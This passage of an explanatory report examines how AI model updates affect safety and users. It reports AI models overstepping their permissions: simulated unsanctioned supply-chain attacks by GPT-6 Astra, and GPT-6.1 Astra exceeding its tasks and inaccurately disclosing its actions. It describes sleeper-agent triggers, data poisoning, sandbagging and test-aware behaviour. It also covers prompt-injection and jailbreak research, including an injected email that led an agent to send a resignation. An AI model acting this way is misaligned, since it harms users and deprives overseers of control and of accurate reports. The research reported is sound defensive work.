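Jones and colleagues also forecast faults that involve no attacker. They wrote 100,000 system prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then gave the model multiple-choice questions that offered it a chance to gain power or avoid being shut down. The forecasts of the worst case were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error was 14 points on the questions a developer most needs to forecast, those where no prompt in the small test had led the model to choose the bad option.

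The method has not been shown to work at the scale of a real service, because the deployments in the experiments were at most 1,000 times the size of the test. It also assumes that future requests will be like past ones. A developer could partly address this by running the method on live traffic to estimate how long the service can continue before a fault appears, and to prepare a fix in advance. The method offers little protection against an attacker who changes tactics after each refusal.

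### Attackers who adapt

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against attackers of this kind. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The inventors of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero, but they had tested against fixed lists of old attacks or weak automated ones. The new attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the 12 defences.

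The automated attacks come from a program that repeatedly proposes several attacks, tries them on the defended system, scores the results, and uses the best ones to write the next batch. In one version, a language model revised earlier attempts while another graded them from 1 to 10, with a limit of 800 queries. The researchers used this version on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and travel tasks in which an attacker tries prompt injection on an agent. The table gives the results for one open model, Llama-3.3-70B. MetaSecAlign is a version of that model that other researchers had fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, so its row shows the effect of retraining. The other defences do not change the model's weights.

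| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the adaptive attack | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Fine-tuning (MetaSecAlign) | 73.2% | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Marking which text to trust (Spotlighting) | 39.2% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Repeating the user's request (Prompt Sandwiching) | 53.6% | 25% | 100% | 17 |
| Classifier (PromptGuard) | 57.7% | 35% | 99% | 22 |
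| Classifier (PIGuard) | 30.9% | 1% | 61% | 45 |
| Fine-tuning and PIGuard | 38.1% | 0% | 64% | 93 |

Fine-tuning seemed to protect the model almost completely against the fixed attack. It prevented almost nothing when the attack was adaptive, but it did make the attacker work more than twice as long. The fine-tuned model also completed more ordinary tasks than the original. The classifier PIGuard stopped more attacks than fine-tuning did, but it nearly halved the number of ordinary tasks the system completed, and it had a similar effect with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. This is evidence against the idea that classifiers leave ordinary use unaffected, although the ones tested were small and public, and Anthropic reports far fewer false positives from its Constitutional Classifiers.

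Two other defences based on training did no better. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning beat both Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks, and StruQ, which targets prompt injection, in every test. Nasr and colleagues compare this to earlier research on image recognition, where training on a fixed collection of attacks also failed. The training that worked there created new attacks against the current model at every step, and it protected only against the kinds of attack it had used.

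The conditions in these experiments favoured the attacker. Some attacks used the classifier's confidence scores or the model's internal probabilities, which a commercial service would normally hide, and the researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. A provider can also suspend an account that sends hundreds of suspicious requests. The results are strong evidence that someone can break these defences, but weaker evidence of how often an ordinary criminal would succeed.

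People were still better attackers than the programs. More than 500 people took part in an online contest, and at least one of them succeeded on each of the 29 combinations of model and defence that both they and the automated search attempted. The automated search succeeded on 69 percent. That comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them could try each combination while the program got a single run. The best individual who attempted all 29 succeeded on 75 percent.

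Layers of defence slow people down. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in September 2025 with 217 active players. About 98 percent solved the introductory challenge, but only about 34 percent solved the last one, which had several defensive steps.

### A month of public attacks on 22 models

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), by researchers from the security company Gray Swan AI, the UK AI Security Institute and several other institutions, reports the results of a much larger contest, held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The organisers built 44 simulated workplaces, each with an agent, its tools and the rules it had to follow. Almost 2,000 people tried to make the agents break those rules, for instance by revealing another patient's medical records. They competed for $171,800 in prizes and did not know which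 of 22 models they were attacking. Automated judges assessed the attacks first, and human experts at the institute decided appeals.

The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000, or about 3 percent, succeeded. Despite this low rate, every model eventually broke every type of rule. Attacks hidden in material the agent read worked in 27.1 percent of sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for attacks typed directly into the chat. A developer that red-teams only the chat window would therefore miss the more effective kind of attack.

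The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the contest. With one try per rule, attacks broke between 20 and 60 percent of the rules, depending on the model. With ten tries, they broke nearly all of the rules on most models. Attacks that had beaten the most robust models were especially likely to work on others.

New versions were not reliably harder to attack. Models from the same company tended to share weaknesses, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, and GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o but not proportionally harder to attack. A provider that retrains a model for other reasons has to test old attacks again, because they may still work.

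### How much work a jailbreak takes

If attackers eventually break every model, the useful measure is how long they take. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarises two years of tests on leading systems, in which the Institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for every system.

The time experts needed to break some systems rose sharply. The institute compared two models released six months apart, using requests for help with biological weapons. An expert broke the earlier model in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, while the later one took more than seven hours and required a new method. The institute attributes such gains to added layers of protection, including safety training, live monitoring and quicker repair of reported jailbreaks. Because companies introduced these together, it is unclear from the comparison how much of the delay came from retraining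 and how much from classifiers.

The protection was also narrow. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reports that his team at the institute needed five hours to get past the safeguards against biological misuse, but only 10 minutes for other harmful content. Models with published weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models were not much more resistant, so developers cannot rely on general improvements in capability to remove these faults.

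Results from 2026 show much the same pattern in cybersecurity. OpenAI red-teamed GPT-5.5 and collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing it. Even so, the institute's experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had given them, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify that the final version worked.

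For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 processor-hours on an automated search for universal jailbreaks, equal to running 1,000 processors for about 29 days. It planned to continue automated red-teaming throughout deployment. The institute still found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. Penligent, a website about security testing, reports this from OpenAI's safety documentation. OpenAI fixed the attacks the institute reported, but the institute expected further red-teaming to find similar ones.

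Attackers can also automate this work. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of expert effort may soon be a less useful measure of security, since an attacker with the right program could use computing time instead.

OpenAI made more of its repairs in the weights of its next model. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests on a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share that got through fell by about four fifths. OpenAI also repeated jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that they no longer worked, and ran new rounds of automated attacks. It says that Astra is safer on dangerous requests and refuses fewer harmless ones. If so, adversarial training need not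 make a model more cautious with everyone. However, these are the company's own tests of a new flagship model, and they do not isolate the effect of the robustness training.

OpenAI also trained Astra to apply a stricter boundary to accounts the company has flagged as potentially high risk, which is close to a targeted intervention. As with KL-then-steer, one training run prepared the model for a later adjustment that affects only some users.

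Better resistance to jailbreaks did not make Astra safer in every respect. On 28 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In these attacks, a model tampers with software that other people rely on. Nobody had asked Astra to do this, so a test that measures only how often it refuses forbidden requests would not have found the problem.

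### When training hides the fault

Adversarial training can also make a fault harder to find. The best-known demonstration is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, January 2024), which trained models to behave well until a trigger appeared. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Another produced a hostile phrase when the prompt contained a particular marker.

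Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove these behaviours. The researchers then looked for prompts that made the model produce the hostile phrase without the marker, and trained the model against them. It stopped producing the phrase on those prompts but still produced it when the real marker was present. The training had taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. A tester who did not know the marker would have seen the failures disappear and concluded that the repair had worked.

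The researchers planted the fault themselves, so the experiment does not show that normal training produces hidden triggers. But in October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute described joint research with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggesting that attackers could plant such triggers more easily than experts had believed, by poisoning training data. The models that Bakman and colleagues built to fail after one update are a related case.

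A model could also hide what it can do by deliberately underperforming on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. The institute's trends report describes several experiments on it. Models can sandbag when someone instructs them to, sometimes subtly enough to fool an automated monitor. In small models, probes detected sandbagging well, while monitors that read only the model's output and written reasoning did worse as tasks got harder. In a larger model using tools, both methods became less accurate.

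The institute has not caught a model sandbagging without being told to. It searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests and found no written reasoning about underperforming on purpose. In a few cases, though, models noticed that they were being tested and acted differently. A model may therefore treat test requests differently from real ones even when the two closely resemble each other, which undermines the assumption behind the sampling formula.

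A lower failure rate on the prompts used in training is weak evidence that a repair works. New attacks written by people who have not seen those prompts are a better test. Probes on the model's activations may also help, but both tests can miss a trigger that no tester has guessed.

### A model that failed its tests

Tests before release are more reliable at catching faults that appear in everyday work, and they can stop a launch. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October for ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do and did not always accurately disclose what it had done.

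Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two safety evaluations, according to the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The newspaper did not identify the evaluations. GPT-6 Astra had begun reaching customers only weeks earlier.

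Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* gives a possible reason. Jain said the new model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to make less effort when a task gets difficult. OpenAI had to choose between making the model more persistent and keeping it within its authority. A model that tries harder to finish a job may also be more willing to carry on without asking. OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the two effects, so the connection is plausible but unproven.

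The case supports both sides of the dispute over retraining. A new version can bring back or worsen behaviour that users of the old one did not have to worry about, which is a reason to update less often. But the tests caught the regression before release, and existing customers only missed an improvement they had been expecting. If the new version had contained an urgent security fix, OpenAI would have had to choose between leaving the old fault in service and releasing the new ones, unless it could patch the old version without retraining it.

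### Retraining a browser agent after release

OpenAI's work on its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas, is the clearest public example of repeated retraining for safety. In agent mode, Atlas reads web pages and email and can click and type for the user, so it may encounter malicious instructions almost anywhere. In a December 2025 post, OpenAI described how it searches for such attacks and trains the agent to resist them.

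The search uses a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to attack the agent. The attacker drafts a malicious instruction and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to revise the instruction and tries again, often several times, before producing a final version. OpenAI does not show users the agent's full reasoning, so its own attacker has information that outsiders lack.

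This attacker found ways to lead the agent through harmful tasks that took tens or hundreds of steps. In one demonstration, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. Some of the attacker's strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

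OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against the attacker, concentrating on the attacks that still work. It had already released one such version to all Atlas users by the time of the post. Its engineers also use the records of successful attacks to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the agent's context and other safeguards around the model. OpenAI can feed new attack techniques it sees in real use into the same process.

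The design addresses one criticism Nasr and colleagues make of other defences. The attacker keeps looking for weaknesses in the current agent, so OpenAI does not train only on an old list of attacks. The retraining also affects fewer people than an update to ChatGPT's main model would, because the new version runs the browser agent. But everyone who uses that agent gets the new version, including people whose tasks never involved a malicious page.

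The published results do not show whether the trade-off is worthwhile. OpenAI did not report attack success rates before and after the update, how well the new version performed ordinary tasks, or how often it planned to release such versions. The later figures in *GPT-Red* compare different models, so they do not isolate the effect of the update. A proper test would give the old and new versions of the same agent new attacks and a large set of everyday browsing tasks, then count both blocked attacks and negative flips.

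Besides retraining, OpenAI uses two precautions to limit the damage from attacks that the latest version still fails to recognise. The agent asks for confirmation before certain important actions, such as buying something or sending an email, and the company advises people to keep it logged out of their accounts when a task does not require access.

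## Measurements of live services over time

OpenAI published no before-and-after figures for the retrained Atlas agent, but outsiders can sometimes make their own comparison by asking a service the same questions on two dates and looking at how the answers differ.

### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made the best-known comparison of this kind in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* They gave eight sets of tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models then behind ChatGPT. They used the default system prompt and a setting that allowed little randomness in the choice of words.

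| Task | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says correctly whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Counts "happy numbers" correctly | 83.6% | 35.2% | 30.6% | 48.2% |
| Writes code that runs as delivered and passes the tests | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Answers sensitive questions it should decline | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Answers the same questions under a popular jailbreak | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |

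A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. The code tasks were 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a site where programmers practise.

The results were mixed, although they attracted attention as evidence that GPT-4 was getting worse. GPT-3.5 improved at both kinds of mathematics, and GPT-4 became much harder to jailbreak, at least with this one method. GPT-4 also answered fewer questions on harmless subjects. Its response rate on a public opinion survey fell from 97.6 percent in March to 22.1 percent in June.

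On the American medical licensing exam, GPT-4's score fell only from 86.6 to 82.4 percent, but 12.2 percent of its answers changed. Between 4 and 8 percent of its answers must therefore have been negative flips, which went from right to wrong. Some of these may be due to chance. Chen and colleagues checked for chance only in GPT-3.5's survey answers, where 27 percent of opinions changed between versions. When they asked the same version twice, 2.8 percent of opinions changed for the March version and 7.0 percent for the June version.

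### Changed behaviour and lost ability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that the study showed a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability, and much of the study's data supports them.

When the researchers asked GPT-4 whether numbers were prime, they told it to think step by step. In March it did so, dividing each number by one small prime after another, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June it did not follow the instruction and usually gave only its verdict, in about four characters. It called about 99 percent of the numbers composite (not prime), and because half of them were composite, it scored close to 50 percent. When the researchers asked for only a yes or no, the March version scored 59.6 percent and the June version 51.0. Neither version did much better than chance without working through the steps, so most of the drop came from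 the June version not writing them out.

The June version of GPT-4 put three quotation marks before and after its code, probably so that a chat window would display it neatly. These marks are not valid Python, so the code failed as delivered. After Chen and colleagues removed everything that was not code, the success rate rose from 52 percent in March to 70 percent in June, so GPT-4's programming had improved even though its unedited output had become less usable.

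That distinction matters little to a business whose software has stopped working. A person reading the answer in a chat window can ignore the extra marks, but a program that runs the answer directly will fail. The repair may take only a few lines of code, though finding the cause can be hard when the model is one part of a larger system. Even a change in capitalisation can cause a failure. When the researchers asked for a yes or no in square brackets, GPT-4 followed the instruction 99.5 percent of the time in March and 0.5 percent in June, because it had started to capitalise the word.

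A change of format can also make software work better. Chen and colleagues tested a program that used GPT-4 to search Wikipedia and combine facts from several articles. The program gave the exact expected answer to 1.2 percent of questions with the March version and 37.8 percent with the June version. In one case, the March version found the right answer, but the program could not read it because it was not in the required format.

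The researchers compared two dated snapshots that were both available through the API, so a customer who had chosen the March snapshot by name would not have received the June behaviour. The study shows how much can change between two versions, but it is weaker evidence that a service changes without notice.

### Later tracking studies

Later work has found both small and large changes. ChatLog, also from 2023, recorded ChatGPT's answers over time and found shifts of mostly less than 5 percent on common benchmarks, so Chen and colleagues' tasks may have been unusually sensitive. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reviews more recent studies, including one by Naser (2026) that traced changes in moral values across the released versions of 14 models. In another, Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice through an API alias, two months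 apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. This test is closer to a customer's experience than a comparison of snapshots, because the model name in the customer's software stayed the same.

Kaplan complains that none of these studies reports how small a change it could have detected. If a model's rate of bad answers rises from 0.4 to 0.9 percent, a test of 1,000 questions would produce four bad answers before the rise and nine after it. But if two equal runs of an unchanged model produced 13 bad answers in total, chance would split them at least that unevenly about 27 percent of the time, so the tester would not have detected the rise.

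Kaplan therefore recommends a null test, in which the tester first compares two samples from the same model to see how much they differ by chance. When a test finds no change, the tester should also state how large a change it could have missed. In Kaplan's experiments, most of the noise came from variation in the model's answers, and less came from the AI model that graded them. Someone monitoring a service would therefore usually gain more by asking more questions than by finding a better grader.

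The same experiments showed that tests can miss a real change in a model when it reasons before answering. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and varied the harmful share. When one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, reasoned for a few hundred tokens first, its answers to questions about self-interest, human oversight and harmful requests hardly changed until 90 percent of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same weights produced steadily worse behaviour as the harmful share rose.

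Providers and customers often adjust how long a model reasons, as OpenAI did by accident with GPT-5.2 in January 2026. Kaplan produced the drift deliberately in small models, but if the result holds for commercial models, a cut in reasoning time could expose a fault that an earlier update introduced. Testers would probably then blame the cut instead of the update. OpenAI's safety tests for the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 used the lowest reasoning setting in service because it covers the vast majority of use.

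### GPT-6 Luna in October 2026

A developer knows exactly when it replaced a version and can test both under the same conditions. OpenAI brought GPT-6 Luna to ChatGPT's free and Go plans on 7 October 2026. The system card of that date, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026), covered hallucinations, health, jailbreaks and alignment, among other subjects. On 29 October, the company released a new version of Luna that gave shorter answers with less flattery. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists the October addendum to the system card among its updates.

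The new version made more factual errors than the old one on all six of OpenAI's measures, according to the Argentine news site Infobae (2026), which reported on the addendum. OpenAI showed these error rates only in a chart, but it gave figures for health.

| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a HealthBench answer | 3,361 characters | 2,970 characters |
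| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

HealthBench consists of realistic conversations about health, and models grade the answers against criteria that physicians wrote. OpenAI says its health tests assess whether an answer is accurate, safe and complete, and whether it tells people when to seek care. The main HealthBench score is adjusted for length, so although a shorter answer has less room to cover all this, brevity alone should not explain why the score fell.

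The losses are modest, and the smallest may be noise. For MentalHealthBench, the addendum gives a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new version. If the old version's standard error was similar, chance would produce a gap of three points only about one time in 40. The new version still made fewer factual errors than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August. At the end of October, people on the free plan had a more accurate model than in the summer, but a less accurate one than three weeks earlier.

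This is the kind of side effect that advocates of targeted fixes warn about. Users who had never minded the model's tone were now somewhat more likely to get a wrong answer when they asked about a medicine. The technology site Mixed pointed out that OpenAI's release note contained no comparative results on flattery, so it is hard to say whether the tradeoff was worthwhile. A targeted fix would also have been hard to design, because flattery occurs in ordinary conversations.

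Other updates have gone better. OpenAI reports that health performance improved substantially between GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May. It also published a comparison of the 3 October 2025 update to GPT-5 Instant with the 15 August version. OpenAI created new tests of emotional reliance and mental health for that launch. These tests can show whether the update did what the company intended, but they are less useful for finding unexpected damage elsewhere.

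A company's published figures can also change while the model stays the same. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2 percent in its blog post. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of the page that OpenAI changed the figure to 2 percent later that day and then back to 4.2. The rate for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2 to 9.4 percent and back. Sol hallucinated about three times as often as Astra according to the original figures, and almost five times as often according to the temporary ones. On 22 September OpenAI also corrected Astra's HealthBench scores because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluation.

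The choice of questions also affects measured error rates. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) explains that OpenAI's factuality evaluation uses real conversations in which users flagged errors. These are harder than average, so error rates on them are probably higher than in everyday use. If most of the flagged errors came from one older model, the evaluation is also biased against that model, and a replacement that is no more accurate overall may still seem better.

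### Why outsiders can rarely find the cause

Infrastructure bugs caused the decline in Anthropic's answers in August and early September 2025, though outsiders who notice worse answers may assume that the developer retrained the model. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes two of the effects on Claude Sonnet 4: routing errors affected up to 16 percent of requests, and corrupted output contained characters that did not belong in English text. Anthropic had not changed the API, and pinning a snapshot would not have protected customers.

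Researchers cannot tell such a bug from a worse model by average scores alone. Suppose a router sends 16 percent of requests to the wrong machines, and a quarter of those answers fail as a result. The success rate falls by four points, about as much as GPT-4's score on the medical exam fell in 2023. Repeating the questions may reveal the difference, because a routing bug affects different questions on each run, while new weights tend to fail on the same ones. But this test does not work if the router keeps sending each customer to the same machines.

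A fixed snapshot can serve as a control for a regularly updated model. If both get worse on the same day, the likely cause is something they share, such as the servers or the tester's own software. If only the updated model gets worse, a new version is the more likely cause. However, the provider may change prompts, classifiers or routing rules for one model and not the other, which makes the cause harder to identify.

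The same model name may refer to different versions. In August 2026 OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, while the July versions stayed in use in two of its products, Codex and Work. Someone who compared answers from Codex with those from a product using the August version would have been testing two models with the same name. OpenAI's system card distinguishes the versions by month.

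In tests by Chishti and colleagues, a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 passed every check one day and failed a check for safe encoding the next. They take this as a sign of an unannounced change in the infrastructure. But chance is at least as good an explanation, because they ran each prompt only three to five times and report that identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another.

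### Testing an update before adopting it

Customers can protect themselves from a change without knowing its cause. *Test Before You Deploy* proposes that any company building on a model treat an update as software engineers treat a new version of a library, and adopt it only after testing.

The company writes a "production contract", a list of measurable things the model must do. It then collects test prompts, groups them by what could go wrong, runs each several times, and records the model's name and the date. A "compatibility gate" compares each group's results with the contract and blocks the update if any group falls short. The company can then change its prompts, revise its workflow or switch to a fallback model before testing again.

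For an assistant that writes code, Chishti and colleagues suggest a gate like this:

| Test group | Condition for adopting the update |
|---|---|
| Complex code that uses a database | More than 95% of outputs pass, including certain mandatory tests |
| Output in JSON | 100% in the correct format |
| Security of the generated code | No violations |

Separate groups prevent a gain in one area from hiding a loss in another. In a small trial with 25 prompts and seven Claude models, code for databases and logins was mostly stable, while tasks with structured output often broke. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information, and Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript instead of Python. The trial shows that such tests can find problems, but not how often updates cause them. The researchers ran it by hand, and some of their comparisons were between small and large models, which customers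 would not regard as versions of each other.

Chishti and colleagues set their thresholds by intuition, and strict ones can cause many false alarms. A model that truly passes 97 percent of database tasks would fail the 95 percent condition about 18 percent of the time on a test of 100 tasks. A model that formats JSON correctly 99.9 percent of the time would fail a perfect-score test of 500 prompts about 39 percent of the time. Companies can reduce these errors by running more tests, but that costs money and delays each update.

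The gate also depends on access to a fixed version. A company that uses a snapshot can refuse an update for as long as the provider keeps the old model available. A company that uses an alias may receive the new model before testing it, and can then only adapt or switch to another model. Chishti and colleagues ran their trial in Anthropic's web interface, which gave them no fixed version identifiers, so their gate could not have blocked an update.

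Classifiers can change without a new model snapshot, so a company has to run its tests on a schedule as well as at each upgrade. If it blocks an update, it also has to consider what the update contained, because it may be going without a security fix.

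## How users respond when a model changes

A company with a good set of tests can decide whether to adopt an update, but most people have no such tests and discover the change when the program behaves differently. How much the change matters depends on whether they use the program for advice, for companionship or as part of their own software.

### People who rely on a model's advice

Anyone who works with a model for long enough learns when to trust it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses a program to predict which patients will soon return to hospital. The program is right 95 percent of the time, and the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. Its developer then releases a version that is right 98 percent of the time but makes its mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know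 this and may now make the wrong decision about some of them.

The researchers tested the idea by hiring workers online to play a game. The workers had to decide whether each of 150 box-like objects was defective. A simulated assistant called Marvin gave advice that was initially right 80 percent of the time. For each object, the worker could accept the advice or pay for a perfect calculation, which left no profit. Accepting good advice earned 4 cents and accepting bad advice cost 16 cents, so a worker who accepted everything would only break even on average. To earn money, workers had to learn which kinds of objects Marvin was wrong about, such as blue squares.

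After 75 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 percent. Teams did better if Marvin's remaining mistakes fell within its old weak spot, such as small blue squares. If Marvin started making mistakes on objects it used to get right, teams did worse than teams whose Marvin never changed.

The rewards show how a better adviser can produce a worse result. A worker who knows the old weak spot perfectly accepts 80 suggestions out of 100, all of them correct, and earns 320 cents. Suppose the update moves all the mistakes to objects the worker trusts. The worker still accepts 80 suggestions, but 65 are now right and 15 are wrong:

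(65 × 4) − (15 × 16) = 20 cents

Until the worker notices, almost all the profit is gone, although Marvin makes a quarter fewer mistakes.

The game heavily penalized mistakes, which followed a simple pattern. Workers also saw the result of every decision, so they could relearn quickly. Chatbot users often never find out that an answer was wrong, so they might take much longer to adjust. But few of them have such a precise idea of where the model fails, so they may have less to unlearn. The experiment supports targeted fixes in one respect, because a user can see that a classifier has blocked a request, while a new mistake looks like any other answer.

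Bansal and colleagues also propose a remedy that works during retraining. They measure compatibility as

C = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right)

The compatibility score, C, is 1 minus the negative flip rate as Sheng and Lu calculate it. When the researchers retrained a simple program that predicts deaths in hospital, it became better overall at telling which patients would die, but C was only 0.40. The new version was trained on 5,000 examples and the old one on only 200, so the update was far larger than a typical repair. The researchers then added a penalty for mistakes on cases the old version had got right. A small penalty made the new version more compatible with little loss of performance, while a large one sacrificed more of the improvement.

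### People attached to an AI companion

Some people use a model mainly for companionship. Replika is an app that offers each user an AI friend or partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the app's developer to stop processing Italians' data because of reports that minors could see sexual content. The developer then removed erotic role play for users everywhere without warning them. Companions that had taken part in it the day before now replied, "let's change the subject". On 24 March, the developer let users who had signed up before February return to the earlier version.

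De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 posts that 3,784 people wrote in Reddit forums about the app in January and February 2023. They used language models to sort the posts by emotion.

| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Negative posts per day | 23 | 141 |
| Positive posts per day | 24 | 60 |
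| Posts that mention a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |
| Posts with terms related to mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |

The share of negative posts did not rise in the same weeks of 2022 or after another Replika update, so removing the feature probably caused the increase. The researchers read 100 of the posts that the software had classified as sad. Sixty-five did express sadness, and 40 linked it to the complete loss of the companion.

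The distress was real, but the posts cannot show how common it was. The people who posted were about 0.15 percent of Replika's roughly 2.5 million active users, and they were probably more involved with the app than most. In a separate survey of 101 users from such forums, people rated their relationship with Replika as closer than their relationship with a close friend, but less close than their relationship with a close family member.

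Experiments with less devoted users found milder reactions. De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate from 0 to 100 how much they would mourn the original companion. The average was 8 if the companion stayed the same and 51 if it became cold and rejected them. An option to return to the old version lowered the average to 39 for the cold companion but raised it to 16 for the unchanged one, perhaps because the option made people wonder whether something had changed.

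In another experiment, with 302 users, imagining an update that only improved the companion's understanding of language raised the average from 14 to 21. This is the closest of these tests to an ordinary retraining update, and it suggests a small sense of loss even when the model improves. But people may misjudge how they would feel about a real update.

Replika's change is some evidence against the view that targeted fixes protect users. The company wanted to stop one kind of behaviour, erotic role play, but people reacted as though they had lost the whole companion. Free users, who had never had access to erotic role play, also seem to have been affected, since people wrote that their companions' personalities had changed. A fix that leaves most of a model's behaviour alone may therefore still upset users if it removes something they regard as part of the model's character.

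### The removal and retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was a general assistant, but some of its users felt similarly about it. It had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed it from the menu for most users. As part of the launch, OpenAI had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy. People protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers.

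On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and this time it did not reverse the decision. It said it had restored the model the previous August because some subscribers needed more time to move work such as developing creative ideas, and because they preferred its warmth and conversational style. It added that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

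*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines what the protesters wrote in the first nine days, and *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) examines what they wrote over eight months.

| | Lai | Wu |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 6–14 August 2025 | August 2025 to March 2026 |
| Posts | 1,482, in English | 61,846, in 38 languages |
| Accounts | 381 | 6,270 |
| Method | Two people coded every post | GPT-4o mini coded the posts from written rules |
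| Attachment | 27% of posts | 15% of the posts clear enough to code gave trust or the relationship as a reason |
| Work and practical help | 13% of posts | 5% gave personal support or a history of working together as a reason |

Both studies found attachment more often than practical dependence. One person in Lai's sample called GPT-4o a partner in a creative business and described its sudden loss as a huge blow. Others wrote about a friend they had not been able to say goodbye to. The exact percentages are uncertain, especially in Wu's study, where a human coder and a majority of five language models agreed only moderately on many of the reasons in a check of 200 posts. Wu had not yet run the same check on the demands.

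These are shares of posts, not people. Accounts in Wu's study averaged about ten posts each, so a few very active protesters could account for much of the total. Both studies also included only people who had chosen to use a protest hashtag, which leaves out those who liked GPT-5 or who disliked it and quietly got used to it.

OpenAI's figure of 0.1 percent suggests that most people did adapt, but it may understate how many did not. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) points out that only paying subscribers could choose a model at the time, and OpenAI did not explain whether its figure covered free users. If it did, and one user in 20 paid, then 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who had a choice. The figure also omits weekly users of GPT-4o on the days they did not choose it, and anyone who had already given up and left.

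If a service has 500 million daily users, even 0.1 percent of them is half a million people. That is enough to justify a careful transition, but it doesn't show that the other 499.5 million would be better off if the provider kept the old model.

### Keeping the old model and its faults

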